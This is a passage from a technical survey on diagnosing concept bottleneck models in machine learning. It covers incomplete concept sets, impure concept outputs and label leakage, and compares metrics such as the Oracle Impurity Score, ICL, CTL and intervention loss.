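**The label predictor is too simple.** Suppose the label is parity (whether an odd number of the three bits are 1) and annotators recorded all three bits. The concept set is complete, and a lookup table would get every case right. But no single bit correlates with parity, so logistic regression would give every photograph a probability of 50%, and the concepts would look useless. Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete concept set and a misspecified label predictor as separate causes of leakage. A ceiling measured only with a linear predictor can't distinguish between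 them.

**The concept labels are noisy.** In the majority-label example, if all three bits are annotated but each annotation is wrong one time in ten, the ceiling drops from 100% to 86.4%. The apparent incompleteness is 0.54 bit, which is more than the 0.5 bit lost by leaving out d. The remedy is better annotation of the existing concepts, but these figures alone can't distinguish noisy labels from a missing concept. If re-annotating a sample raises the ceiling on that sample, noise was at least part of the problem.

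Noise is common. *Measuring What Matters* surveys the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on these models and finds annotator errors or uncertainty in six. Copying labels across a whole class, as on CUB, can cause the opposite error and raise the ceiling, because the labels then contain information about the answer that no annotator got from the individual picture.

**There is too little data.** PH2, a dataset of skin lesions, has only 200 images. With a few hundred examples, a flexible predictor may overfit and score below the best accuracy the concepts allow. The unrestricted model usually loses more accuracy because it has to learn from pixels, and if it is badly trained, an incomplete concept set can look complete. A simple check is to train each model on half the data and then on all of it. If accuracy is still rising, the estimate has not converged.

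A concept set can be complete for one population and incomplete for another. The main experiment in *Measuring What Matters* uses drawings of two made-up types of robot, assigned by a known rule that depends partly on whether the feet are pointy or flat. One concept set replaced the pointy-or-flat concept with six specific foot shapes, the only ones in the training data. Each shape is either pointy or flat, so for the training robots the set was missing nothing about the feet. But 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes, and for these all six foot concepts were false. With every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the rest. With the original pointy-or-flat concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

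The same experiment shows why the unrestricted model's accuracy is not an upper limit. That model reached 88%, while a bottleneck model with the rule's own concepts reached 92.0% after correction. One of those concepts, whether the robot has knees, could not be seen at the images' resolution, so the concept labels contained information that the network could not get from the images.

**The unrestricted model exploits a spurious cue.** Suppose annotators recorded a, b and d, the clerk flipped one label in ten, and somebody stamped the recorded label in the corner of each photograph. The concepts allow at most 90% accuracy, while an unrestricted model reaches 100% by reading the stamp. Incompleteness is 0.469 bit. This is correct by the definition because the input contains label information that the concepts lack, but nobody would want to add "stamp" to the concept set. Real cues are less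 obvious, such as a background, a ruler next to a skin lesion or a particular hospital's scanner. Masking the suspected region, or testing on data from another source, shows how much of the gap depends on such cues.

### Concept sets written by language models

A language model can write a list of concepts from the class names alone. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, can then fill in the concept values for each image. These "label-free" methods avoid most of the annotation work, but they leave no true concept labels to run the test on. Researchers have mostly judged these concept sets by the accuracy of the finished model, which is weak evidence that a set is either complete or incomplete.

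Espinosa Zarlenga argues that generated concept sets are usually incomplete, because label-free models still perform worse than ordinary networks in their own developers' evaluations. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the shortfall could also come from CLIP misjudging the concepts or from the linear label predictor that most of these models use.

High accuracy is even weaker evidence that a concept set is complete. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained models of a common label-free design on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The models exceeded 85% accuracy whether the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. In this design, the concept predictor multiplies the image features by one matrix, and the label predictor multiplies the result by another. The two multiplications are equivalent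 to one, so with enough varied concepts the model is just a linear classifier on the image features, whatever the concepts are called.

Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear step into the concept predictor so that the choice of concepts affects accuracy. They also propose a check before training, which converts each image's concept scores into a probability distribution and computes its entropy. The entropy is low when only a few concepts score highly for the image. This check is useful for catching irrelevant concepts, but it doesn't measure completeness, because entropy can be low for every image even when the list has no entry for scales.

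The most favourable accuracy results come from concepts learned automatically instead of written by people. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that selects concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. The selected sets matched or beat the original network on six datasets. On five of these, the method needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole dictionary. The sets are close to complete in Yeh and colleagues' sense, relative to the network they came from. However, the features vary in strength, so the result doesn't show that a person who knew only which concepts were present could name the class.

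Comparisons between concept lists give some further clues:

- In *Concepts in Motion* (2025), a study of video classification, five lists that GPT-5 wrote from the same prompt led to only moderately different accuracies. That shows stability, but all five lists could have the same gaps.
- In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), general predefined concept lists beat language-model lists by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points on four image networks. The explanation offered there is that generated lists introduce spurious and hallucinated associations, which is a different fault from missing concepts.
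- *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence of gaps. Some generated concepts never appeared in the images, or CLIP could not detect them, and removing these left some classes with no concept at all. One such class can still be identified by elimination, but two cannot be told apart. The proposed remedy is a software agent that looks for such classes and writes new concepts for them.

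A labelling problem can also easily be mistaken for an incomplete concept list. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) kept the experts' concept lists and used vision-language models only to label the concepts. On some tasks, these labels differed considerably from the experts'. Models often predicted the right class from poor concepts.

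The robot experiment in *Measuring What Matters* included 12 concepts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The label-free model that used them had an accuracy of 72.7%, which fell to 64.1% when the researchers corrected its concept outputs. Accuracy fell by about as much when they rounded the model's own outputs to yes or no without correcting them. The label predictor had learned to rely on the graded scores and did badly without them, so 64.1% should not be read as the highest accuracy possible with Gemini's concepts. Measuring that limit would require training a new label predictor on the true labels for those 12 concepts.

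None of this work shows that a language model has written a complete concept set, and most of the evidence against completeness is indirect. A small annotation effort would test any particular list more directly. People could judge whether each generated concept is present or absent in a sample of images, after which the ordinary ceiling test applies. This would take 6,000 yes-or-no judgements for 12 concepts and 500 images, and would also reveal any concepts that people cannot judge from the picture.

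## Testing whether one concept's output reveals other concepts

One test for impurity is to train a small classifier to predict one concept from another concept's output. But real concepts are correlated. Birds with black wings often have black tails, for example, so a classifier may be able to predict the tail from the wing output even if that output is pure. The test therefore needs a baseline, which is how well the true wing label predicts the tail.

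### What correlated concepts do to a model

Correlation between concepts in the training data affects what a model learns. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, generated pictures of 3D shapes in which a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of triangles) tended to appear together. They then tested the concept predictor on pictures without this correlation. With the full training set, accuracy fell only when the correlation exceeded about 0.9, and only for the icosphere. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time. It had learned to detect the torus and used that for both outputs. With less training data, accuracy began to fall at weaker correlations.

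An ordinary test set hides this problem because it has the same correlations as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues therefore split the test pictures for each pair of concepts into those with both or neither and those with exactly one. A model that has learned the two concepts separately should do about equally well on both groups. On CUB, accuracy for strongly correlated pairs, such as yellow underparts and a yellow belly, was lower on the pictures with exactly one. Giving such pictures more weight in training helped with the 3D shapes, raising icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

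A concept's output is impure if it predicts a different concept instead of its own. If the two concepts always occur together in the test data, each true label completely reveals the other, so no comparison on that data can detect the substitution. Before trusting a result that shows no impurity, it helps to count the examples where only one concept in each pair occurs.

### The purity matrix and the Oracle Impurity Score

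Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned the comparison with true labels into a score for the whole model. For k concepts, the procedure is:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small helper network to predict the true value of concept j from output i alone. Record its AUC on held-out data. The results form a k × k table called the purity matrix.
2. Do the same with the true label of concept i in place of its output. This gives the oracle matrix, which is the baseline.
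3. Subtract the second matrix from the first and combine the differences:

Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences).

AUC runs from 0.5 to 1, so no difference can exceed 0.5 and the score lies between 0 and 1. The helpers are small, with a single hidden layer of 32 units, but each matrix requires 12,544 of them for CUB's 112 concepts.

For example, suppose a model has two concepts, black wings and black tail. Half of all birds have black wings, half have black tails, and the two traits are both present or both absent in 90% of photographs. The wing output encodes both traits, like the earlier (a, b) output, while the tail output is an exact copy of the tail label.

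| Predicted from | AUC for wings | AUC for tail |
|---|---|---|
| Wing output | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tail output | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| True wing label | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| True tail label | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The top two rows are the purity matrix and the bottom two are the oracle matrix. They differ only in how well the wing output predicts the tail, with an AUC of 1.0 in the purity matrix and 0.9 in the oracle matrix. The OIS is therefore (2/2) × √0.1² = 0.1. The tail output's AUC of 0.9 for wings is high, but it equals the oracle baseline and so adds nothing to the OIS.

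If the two traits were independent, the baseline would be 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the same wing output would give an OIS of 0.5. The score is lower for correlated traits because their higher baseline leaves less for the output to reveal. This is reasonable, but scores from datasets with different correlations are therefore not comparable.

Another problem with squaring is that an output that carries too little information raises the score, just as one that carries too much does. Suppose the wing output is a hard concept that is wrong on a random 5% of photographs. Its AUC is 0.95 for wings and 0.86 for the tail, both below the baseline, yet the OIS is 0.064. The signed differences are more useful for diagnosis than the total. A positive difference off the diagonal suggests impurity, while a negative difference on the diagonal means the output predicts its own concept poorly.

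### What accuracy fails to show

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two models on the three-number data of Mahinpei and colleagues. The models had the same architecture, except that one passed on probabilities and the other logits. Their average concept accuracy was almost identical, and both predicted the label almost perfectly. But the logits were correlated with one another, even though the concepts in this data are independent.

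A second experiment used hand-built outputs for five mildly correlated concepts, so the right answer was known. In the pure version, each output was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. The impure version divided each of these ranges into 16 narrow bins, one for each combination of the other four concepts. In both versions, rounding an output correctly shows whether its concept is present, but an impure output also reveals the other four concepts.

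The OIS was 4.7% for the pure outputs and 22.6% for the impure ones. Scores borrowed from research on disentanglement, which tries to give each factor of variation its own part of a representation, barely differed between the two. One of these scores, based on mutual information, was 99.93% for both.

The two OIS figures also show the limits of the method. The pure outputs should have scored zero. The impure outputs would have scored about 75% with a helper that could read the bins perfectly, judging from the correlation built into the data. With the trained helpers, they scored less than a third of that. So a low OIS may mean that the outputs are pure, or that the helpers were too weak to read what the outputs contain.

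The OIS also evaluates each output separately, so it can miss information spread over several. To detect such information, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the Niche Impurity Score (NIS). It measures how well a concept can be predicted from the outputs that are not strongly correlated with it, averaged over different cut-offs for "strongly". A score of 50% means no impurity. But unlike the OIS, the NIS does not subtract what the true concepts reveal about each other, so it can count that information as impurity. The pure outputs scored 66% and the impure ones 72%.

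### Objections to the score, and an alternative

Parisini and colleagues raise two objections to the OIS. First, it was well above zero for hard models on every dataset they tried, and about as high as for some soft models with substantial leakage. Second, it changes from run to run because each evaluation trains new helpers. Repeated evaluations of the same model varied so much that the OIS could not distinguish between pairs of models that behaved very differently under intervention.

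The first objection holds only if hard models are clean by construction, and they are not always. A hard wing output that copies the tail is still impure after rounding. But ordinary mistakes and random error are enough to explain much of the result. Squaring makes every error positive, so errors in different entries never cancel. With many concepts, a typical error of 0.025 in each entry gives an OIS of about 0.05 even if the outputs are perfect.

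Their alternative, the ICL score defined earlier, does not require training helpers. It estimates mutual information directly from the distances between neighbouring data points, and an output that carries too little information does not count as impure. Hard models had ICL scores close to zero on every dataset. In the example above, a wing output that copied the tail would have an ICL of 0.47, so it is unlikely that the hard models were copying one concept into another.

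ICL is not clearly better than the OIS at predicting how much accuracy a model loses when people correct its concepts. Its correlation with that loss was higher in five of eight settings, including CUB (0.67 against 0.44), but slightly lower in the other three.

Comparing outputs only with each other also gives ICL blind spots of its own:

- **Swapped outputs.** Suppose two concepts are independent, and each one's output carries the other concept instead of its own. The outputs are then independent of each other, so ICL is zero. The OIS is 1, its maximum. (Concept accuracy of 50% would also give this away.)
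- **Outputs with a lot of irrelevant detail.** If the wing output encodes both traits and three bits of background texture, the shared information is 1/√4.47 = 0.47 after ICL's division by entropy. The baseline for the true labels is 0.53, so ICL is zero, although the output reveals the tail completely.
- **Vectors.** Estimates of mutual information are biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting a value for single numbers from a value for vectors is not valid. For concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues therefore drop the baseline and report how much each vector reveals about the other true concepts.

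That last measure rose as they strengthened concept supervision, and they interpret the rise as growing impurity. Some of the rise is expected when concepts are correlated, because a vector that represents its own concept better will also predict related concepts better.

The purity matrix works for vectors without modification, because a helper network can take an input of any size. To measure the matrix's noise, one can build the oracle matrix twice, with different random seeds and data splits, and score one against the other. Without noise the score would be zero, so an OIS below the measured score means little.

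### Zero correlation is not independence

If impurity shows up as correlated outputs, removing the correlation might fix it. Concept whitening, a method from 2020, removes the correlations between the dimensions of a hidden layer and rotates the layer so that each concept lines up with one dimension.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from 1 to 6, where the label was whether the digit is less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2", and left "is a 3" out of training. They chose a run that passed all three of the method's own purity checks, including low correlation. They trained a small network to predict each concept from a single dimension, and it predicted all three concepts with over 95% accuracy from any dimension, aligned or not. Always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, since each digit makes up about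 a sixth of the data.

One reason is that each dimension is a grid of values, one for each region of the image. The purity checks had reduced this grid to a single summary number, but later layers of the network received all of it. A purity test should use exactly what the label predictor receives.

The other reason is that correlation only measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose concepts a and b are independent and the output for a takes these values:

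| | b = 1 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| a = 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average output is 0.5 whether b is 1 or 0, so the output's correlation with b is zero. But b can still be read from the output, which is far from 0.5 when b is 1 and close to 0.5 when b is 0, so the impurity is a full bit. Using the raw output as a score for b would give an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and so would logistic regression. This is why the helpers in the purity matrix have to be non-linear.

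Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later used the oracle impurity score (OIS) to evaluate concept whitening and found that its representations were at least as impure as those of methods trained without concept labels.

### Concepts read from the wrong part of the picture

These scores all compare outputs with concept labels and don't measure which part of the picture an output depends on. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, using pictures of two shapes, each independently a triangle or a square. They searched for the changes to pixels outside one shape that most altered the model's output for that shape. They call the average change in output "locality leakage", although it concerns pixels and not label information. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in the deepest. The OIS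 stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth.

The scores differ because the OIS uses only ordinary pictures. If an output is correct on all of those and the shapes are independent, it cannot reveal anything about the other shape, however it responds to strange pixels. The result is therefore less alarming than it sounds. When Raman and colleagues masked a shape in pictures given to the deepest model, the outputs for that shape changed by 0.50 on average, while masking an unrelated shape changed them by only 0.05, so on pictures like these the model mostly relied on the right part of the image.

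The evidence from birds is more worrying. On CUB, masking the relevant body part changed a concept's output by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for masking an unrelated part. In one example, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail colour. Similarly, when Heidemann and colleagues edited the bill out of a photograph, the model still confidently predicted the bill's features.

When concepts are correlated, a model can predict one concept from the others without looking at it. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on the error such a predictor can achieve. Suppose there are s clues, each a known value of another concept. Each clue is present in at least a fraction β of pictures and, when present, gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. With ten clues, β = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the bound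 is about 8%. The proof multiplies the chances of each clue being absent, which treats the clues as independent. Bird traits are not independent, so the true error could be higher than the bound.

The purity matrix can catch some of these cases. If the tail output copies the wings and the two traits agree on 90% of photographs, the tail output predicts the wings with an AUC of 1.0, against a baseline of 0.9. If the traits always agree, the matrix can't reveal the copying. Masking doesn't require photographs where the traits disagree, only the location of each part, so it is a useful second test for strongly correlated concepts.

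### Impurity as error correction

Parisini and colleagues suggest that impurity can also help a model by acting as an "internal error-correcting tool", because the label predictor can recover a badly predicted concept from the other outputs. Suppose the tail output is wrong on 10% of photographs, and the outputs for the wings and back each contain a separate reading of the tail that is also wrong on 10%. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is wrong on 2.8%.

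Voting helps to the extent that the three readings fail independently. If the tail is blurred, all three may fail together, and then voting doesn't help. Such shared failures seem likely when one network computes every output from the same features. The evidence for error correction is also thin. Parisini and colleagues cite Heidemann and colleagues, who trained no label predictor and so could not test the idea. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did find that smaller networks had both less accurate concepts and a higher OIS, as error correction would predict, but mistakes raise the OIS even without error correction.

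Hidden redundancy also makes corrections incomplete, because a person who corrects the tail output leaves the old readings of the tail in the other two outputs. Relationships between concepts can be used more openly. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) describe a method that fills in uncertain concepts from those a person has already confirmed. For instance, confirming that a bird's body is white also rules out black. They show that this method makes interventions more effective.

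They also found that models do not reliably learn such relationships by themselves. In a dataset of coloured digits where each digit always had the same colour, a concept embedding model's vectors matched digits to their colours for only 87% of concepts on average. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* represents the dependencies between concepts explicitly, and it showed no sign of label leakage in two tests. A model can therefore use one concept to help predict another without encoding extra information in its outputs.

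## Testing whether concept outputs carry extra information about the label

The tests for impurity don't use the label. Leakage concerns the label, and it can occur through differences between concept outputs that are too small to affect any concept's accuracy. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so their true concept labels are identical, and if the two animals are equally common, the best possible accuracy from those labels is 50%. But the concept predictor receives the whole photograph, so it can give cats a slightly higher probability for fur than for tail, and dogs the reverse. Every concept prediction is still right, and the label predictor can tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities.

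### Why training rewards leakage

Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, and leaking can lower this sum because it adds little to the concept loss. Suppose the model would otherwise output 0.99 for both concepts. Lowering one of them to 0.97 adds 0.029 bit to the concept loss, while revealing the animal removes up to a full bit from the label loss. This can lower the sum for any λ below about 34. Lowering the output only to 0.989 adds just 0.0015 bit and can lower the sum for λ up to nearly 700. So no λ removes the incentive entirely, although a label predictor needs very large weights to use such faint signals.

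Parisini and colleagues found much the same in trained models. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, at a higher value for logits than for probabilities. When λ exceeded about 10, models often learned the label poorly or leaked more again. Removing concepts from the annotated set increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. A model can therefore leak even with a complete concept set, because the concept predictor can compute a combination of concepts that a linear label predictor cannot, and pass on the result.

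Correcting a concept can destroy the extra information about the label. If someone sets "fur" to its correct value of 1 in the cat-and-dog model, the fur output exceeds the tail output for every animal, so the model always predicts "cat" and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

### Leakage without joint training

The digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues reached 69% accuracy, instead of the expected 50%, without joint training. The concept predictor's training pictures included no fours or fives, so training only pushed both outputs towards zero on every picture, and they got closer to zero on some pictures than on others. Both outputs correlated with the axis that separates most odd digits from even ones (−0.72 for "is a four" and −0.67 for "is a five").

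Mahinpei and colleagues explain this using the decision boundary, the surface where a concept's probability is 0.5. The probability depends on how far a picture lies from that surface, so two pictures on the same side can have different outputs that round to the same value. Distances from several boundaries can locate a picture quite precisely, as distances from two adjacent walls locate a chair in a room.

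One demonstration used 900 points described by two features. Each point belonged to one of three mutually exclusive concepts, and the label followed a boundary that cut across the concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The outputs of a sequentially trained concept predictor reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the two features directly. When plotted, the outputs looked like a slightly distorted copy of the original points. Squeezing the outputs into the range from 0 to 1 distorted the copy more and reduced accuracy to 89.5%. The amount of leakage therefore depends partly on design choices unrelated to the concepts.

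The concepts don't have to mean anything. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each "concept" as which side of a plane a picture was on. The pictures showed the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the label was again whether the digit was odd or even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from 0-or-1 values | Accuracy from soft outputs | Difference (points) |
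|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

The difference between the two accuracies grows with the number of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues also point to the 0-or-1 column as a sign that hard concepts can carry more information than intended. By the definitions used here, the concepts' own values supply that information, so it is not leakage. The column still shows that a high concept-only ceiling doesn't prove the concepts are sensible. A model's rounded outputs can leak only through their mistakes, because outputs that always equal the concept labels add no information beyond those labels.

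### Accuracy above the ceiling

The easiest test is to compare the model's accuracy on test data with the highest accuracy achievable from the concepts alone. A real excess over that ceiling proves set-level leakage. The 900-point experiment is a clear case, with a model accuracy of 95.9% and a ceiling of 74.5%.

Noisy annotation can cause a false alarm. In the majority-of-three example, if each bit is annotated wrongly one time in ten, the ceiling is 86.4%. Random errors tend to cancel out during training, so a good concept predictor could still output the correct bits, and the model could reach 100%. It would beat the ceiling by 13.6 points only because its concepts were more accurate than the annotations. Re-annotating a sample of test pictures would reveal this, because the model would no longer beat the ceiling on that sample.

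The test also misses leakage when the concept set is complete. Parisini and colleagues measured ceilings of 99.9% or 100% for the full concept sets in all five of their datasets, which leaves little or no room for a surplus however much a model leaks. After they removed some concepts, the ceilings fell to between 66% and 84%, low enough for a surplus to show.

### Rounding the outputs

Another test trains one new label predictor on concept outputs rounded to 0 or 1 and another on the unrounded outputs, then compares their accuracy. In the cat-and-dog example, accuracy drops from 100% with unrounded outputs to 50% with rounded ones. Retraining is important because the original label predictor was trained only on graded numbers and might do badly on exact zeros and ones for that reason alone.

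The robot experiment in *Measuring What Matters* used a quicker version of the test, which replaces a model's concept outputs with their rounded values and needs no retraining. A label-free model whose concept labels came from CLIP lost 11.3 percentage points on the robots concerned when its outputs were rounded, and 14.7 when they were replaced with the correct values. A standard concept bottleneck model trained on accurate labels for the rule's own concepts lost nothing from rounding and gained 25.4 points from the correct values.

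A drop in accuracy after rounding is not always due to leakage, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. Suppose an animal has fur, scales or feathers, and the model gives these probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Fur is the most likely, but all three round to 0. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the lower accuracy of hard models to this problem. Such models predict each concept separately and cannot represent that fur and scales exclude each other.

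*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* gives some evidence for this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a soft model reached 69.6% accuracy and a hard one 68.8%. A third model, which used binary concepts like the hard one but accounted for how they occur together, reached 71.5%. The hard model's 0.8-point shortfall is therefore not evidence of leakage by itself.

Rounding can also miss a leak. The earlier hard output that copied one bit on 90% of photographs and another bit on the rest was already 0 or 1, so rounding would leave it unchanged.

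### Irrelevant concepts

Concepts that are known to be irrelevant to the label should not predict it. The digit experiment used this idea, and Debole and colleagues extend it to a whole concept set:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true value of the first concept, and another to predict it from the model's output for that concept. Record how much better the second one does. The measure is the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number from 0 to 1.
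3. Repeat with the first two concepts, then the first three, until all k are included.
4. Average the differences, counting negative ones as zero, and divide by 1 minus the average F1 score from the true values.

The result, called LEAK, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two concepts. The true values give an F1 score of 0.5 with the weaker concept alone and 0.9 with both, while the outputs give 0.8 and 0.9. The average difference is 0.15 and the divisor is 0.3, so LEAK is 0.5.

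The separate differences are more informative than their average. The last one compares all the outputs with all the true labels, so it repeats the ceiling test with a linear classifier. If a difference appears early and disappears by the end, as in this example, the weaker outputs may only be repeating information that other annotated concepts supply. A difference that persists suggests the outputs contain information the concept set lacks.

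The linear classifiers limit what the test can find. In the parity example with only a and b annotated, the output that encodes both a and d determines the label completely when combined with the output for b, but with the four output values used earlier, a linear classifier gets at most 75% of these cases right.

### Shuffled concepts

A test that takes more compute is to retrain the whole model after shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that each picture gets the full list of labels from another picture. Each concept is as common as before, and concepts occur together as often, but the labels no longer describe the pictures. If the model relies on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance.

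*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports this test on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. The latent class model and a hard model both scored 1.0%. A stochastic model, which describes the dependencies between concept scores with a Gaussian distribution, scored 5.0%. A label-free model scored 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with unshuffled concepts. Its accuracy evidently did not depend on having the right concepts, which agrees with Tapli and colleagues' results with random strings of letters.

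A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. With shuffled labels, a concept predictor does best on new pictures by always outputting each concept's overall frequency, and nearly constant outputs leave little room for leakage. The same network trained on real labels produces much more varied outputs, so it could leak even if the version trained on shuffled labels did not. The test therefore evaluates a training method, and any particular model still needs its own test.

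The same paper supplies one, which replaces a model's concept outputs with the correct values and checks whether accuracy falls. On CIFAR-10, supplying 50 of the 143 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% and raised the hard model's from 86.8% to 89.3%. ("Correct" means correct according to CLIP here, since no person annotated these concepts.)

### Estimating leakage in bits

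Makonnen and colleagues estimate set-level leakage, I(Y; Ĉ | C), with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concept labels, and the other predicts it from both the true concept labels and the concept outputs. The estimate is the first classifier's log loss on held-out data minus the second's. For the cat-and-dog model, the losses are 1 bit and zero, so the estimate is 1 bit.

Log loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so both classifiers need to be calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. Makonnen and colleagues use temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's logits by a single number chosen on validation data. This changes the confidence of each prediction but not the predicted label.

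Without calibration, the estimate can even be negative, though the true value cannot. Suppose nothing leaks and both classifiers are right 90% of the time. The first has 90% confidence in its predictions and a log loss of 0.47 bit. The second, which has more inputs to overfit, has 99% confidence and a log loss of 0.68 bit. The estimated leakage is then −0.21 bit. If some information did leak, the same overconfidence could hide it.

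Makonnen and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, followed the expected trend most reliably and rarely gave negative values. A small neural network was less steady. A random forest often gave negative values, and its results hardly changed with the amount of leakage.

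This evidence is encouraging but limited. In the main experiments, a formula generated the "concept outputs" instead of a trained model. A preliminary experiment with jointly trained models did show leakage falling as λ rose. But these experiments test only whether the estimate moves in the right direction, not whether an estimate of 0.3 bit is accurate.

To measure the noise in a particular case, one can shuffle the concept outputs among examples with identical concept labels and repeat the whole estimate. The shuffled outputs give the second classifier no new information about the label, so the repeated estimate measures only error. This requires several examples for most combinations of concept labels.

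Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing the estimate by the incompleteness, I(Y; X | C), which would give the share of the missing label information that the outputs supply. In the majority example, this share would be 1 for the output that encodes a and d, and 0 for the one that encodes a and b. With a complete concept set, the estimate and the incompleteness are both 0, so finding a leak requires a per-concept score.

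### Equal accuracy, unequal leakage

CTL, the per-concept score defined earlier, is now commonly used, including in *CBM-Bench* and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Like its companion ICL, it requires no retraining, but its results need more careful interpretation than those of the other tests in this section.

Parisini and colleagues' best argument for measuring leakage is a comparison of three pairs of models. The models in each pair had nearly identical concept and label accuracy, but their label accuracy changed very differently when the researchers replaced every concept output with its true value. The intervention loss is how far label accuracy then fell below that of a new label predictor trained on the true concepts.

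| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-number data | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Drawn 2D shapes | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| Rendered 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

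The last model classified every test picture correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 33% when it was given the correct concepts. Nothing in its ordinary test results indicated this problem. CTL and ICL both identified the worse model in each pair, unlike the Oracle Impurity Score. Parisini and colleagues chose these pairs because their accuracies matched, so the table shows that such models exist but not how common they are.

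Across larger groups of models, the correlation between CTL and intervention loss ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes. CTL correlated more strongly with intervention loss than the Oracle Impurity Score did in all eight settings. CTL is therefore useful for comparing versions of a model, but a correlation of 0.49 leaves most of the variation in intervention loss unexplained.

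Intervention loss is also an imperfect standard for judging a leakage score. Parisini and colleagues accept that a model can leak and still respond well to corrections, but they go too far in treating a poor response as certain proof of leakage. In *Measuring What Matters*, the output for whether a robot has knees was no more accurate than a coin flip. A label predictor trained on such an output would learn to ignore it, so correcting it would not help. The model would then do worse than a new label predictor trained on true concepts, so its intervention loss would be positive even without leakage.

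### When a low score deceives

The energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters* had a CTL near zero only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concept outputs.

The test with the model's own answers did find a problem. Any correction makes this model switch to predicting the label from concept values, and setting the same concept to the model's own rounded answers lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points on the robots concerned. Learning the concepts had also made its label predictions worse. When the researchers retrained it without the parts of the loss that teach it concepts, it was about 8 points more accurate before any correction.

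CTL also misses information that reaches the label predictor through side channels. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that accuracy can drop substantially when the label predictor has to work without them. Before trusting a low CTL, it is worth listing everything the label predictor receives and retraining it on the named concept outputs alone. If accuracy then drops sharply, the original predictor was relying on inputs that CTL didn't measure.

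## Separating failures that occur together

The three failures often occur together because a missing concept encourages leakage, and leakage can make outputs impure. If the label depends on information that the annotated concepts lack, that information can only reach the label predictor through the concept outputs, and joint training rewards the concept predictor for encoding it in them. An output that carries label information also carries some information about the other concepts the label depends on, which a purity test can detect.

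Leakage can also hide missing concepts almost completely. Parisini and colleagues point out that concept embedding models on CUB reach essentially the same label accuracy with up to 90% of the concepts removed.

### One task, three models

Mahinpei and colleagues trained three models on their three-number task, where the label is whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive. The models did not receive the numbers themselves. They received sin w + w and cos w + w for each number w, plus the sum of the three squares. All three models used joint training, and the results below are for λ = 0.1:

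- M1 had an output for each of the three concepts, all annotated.
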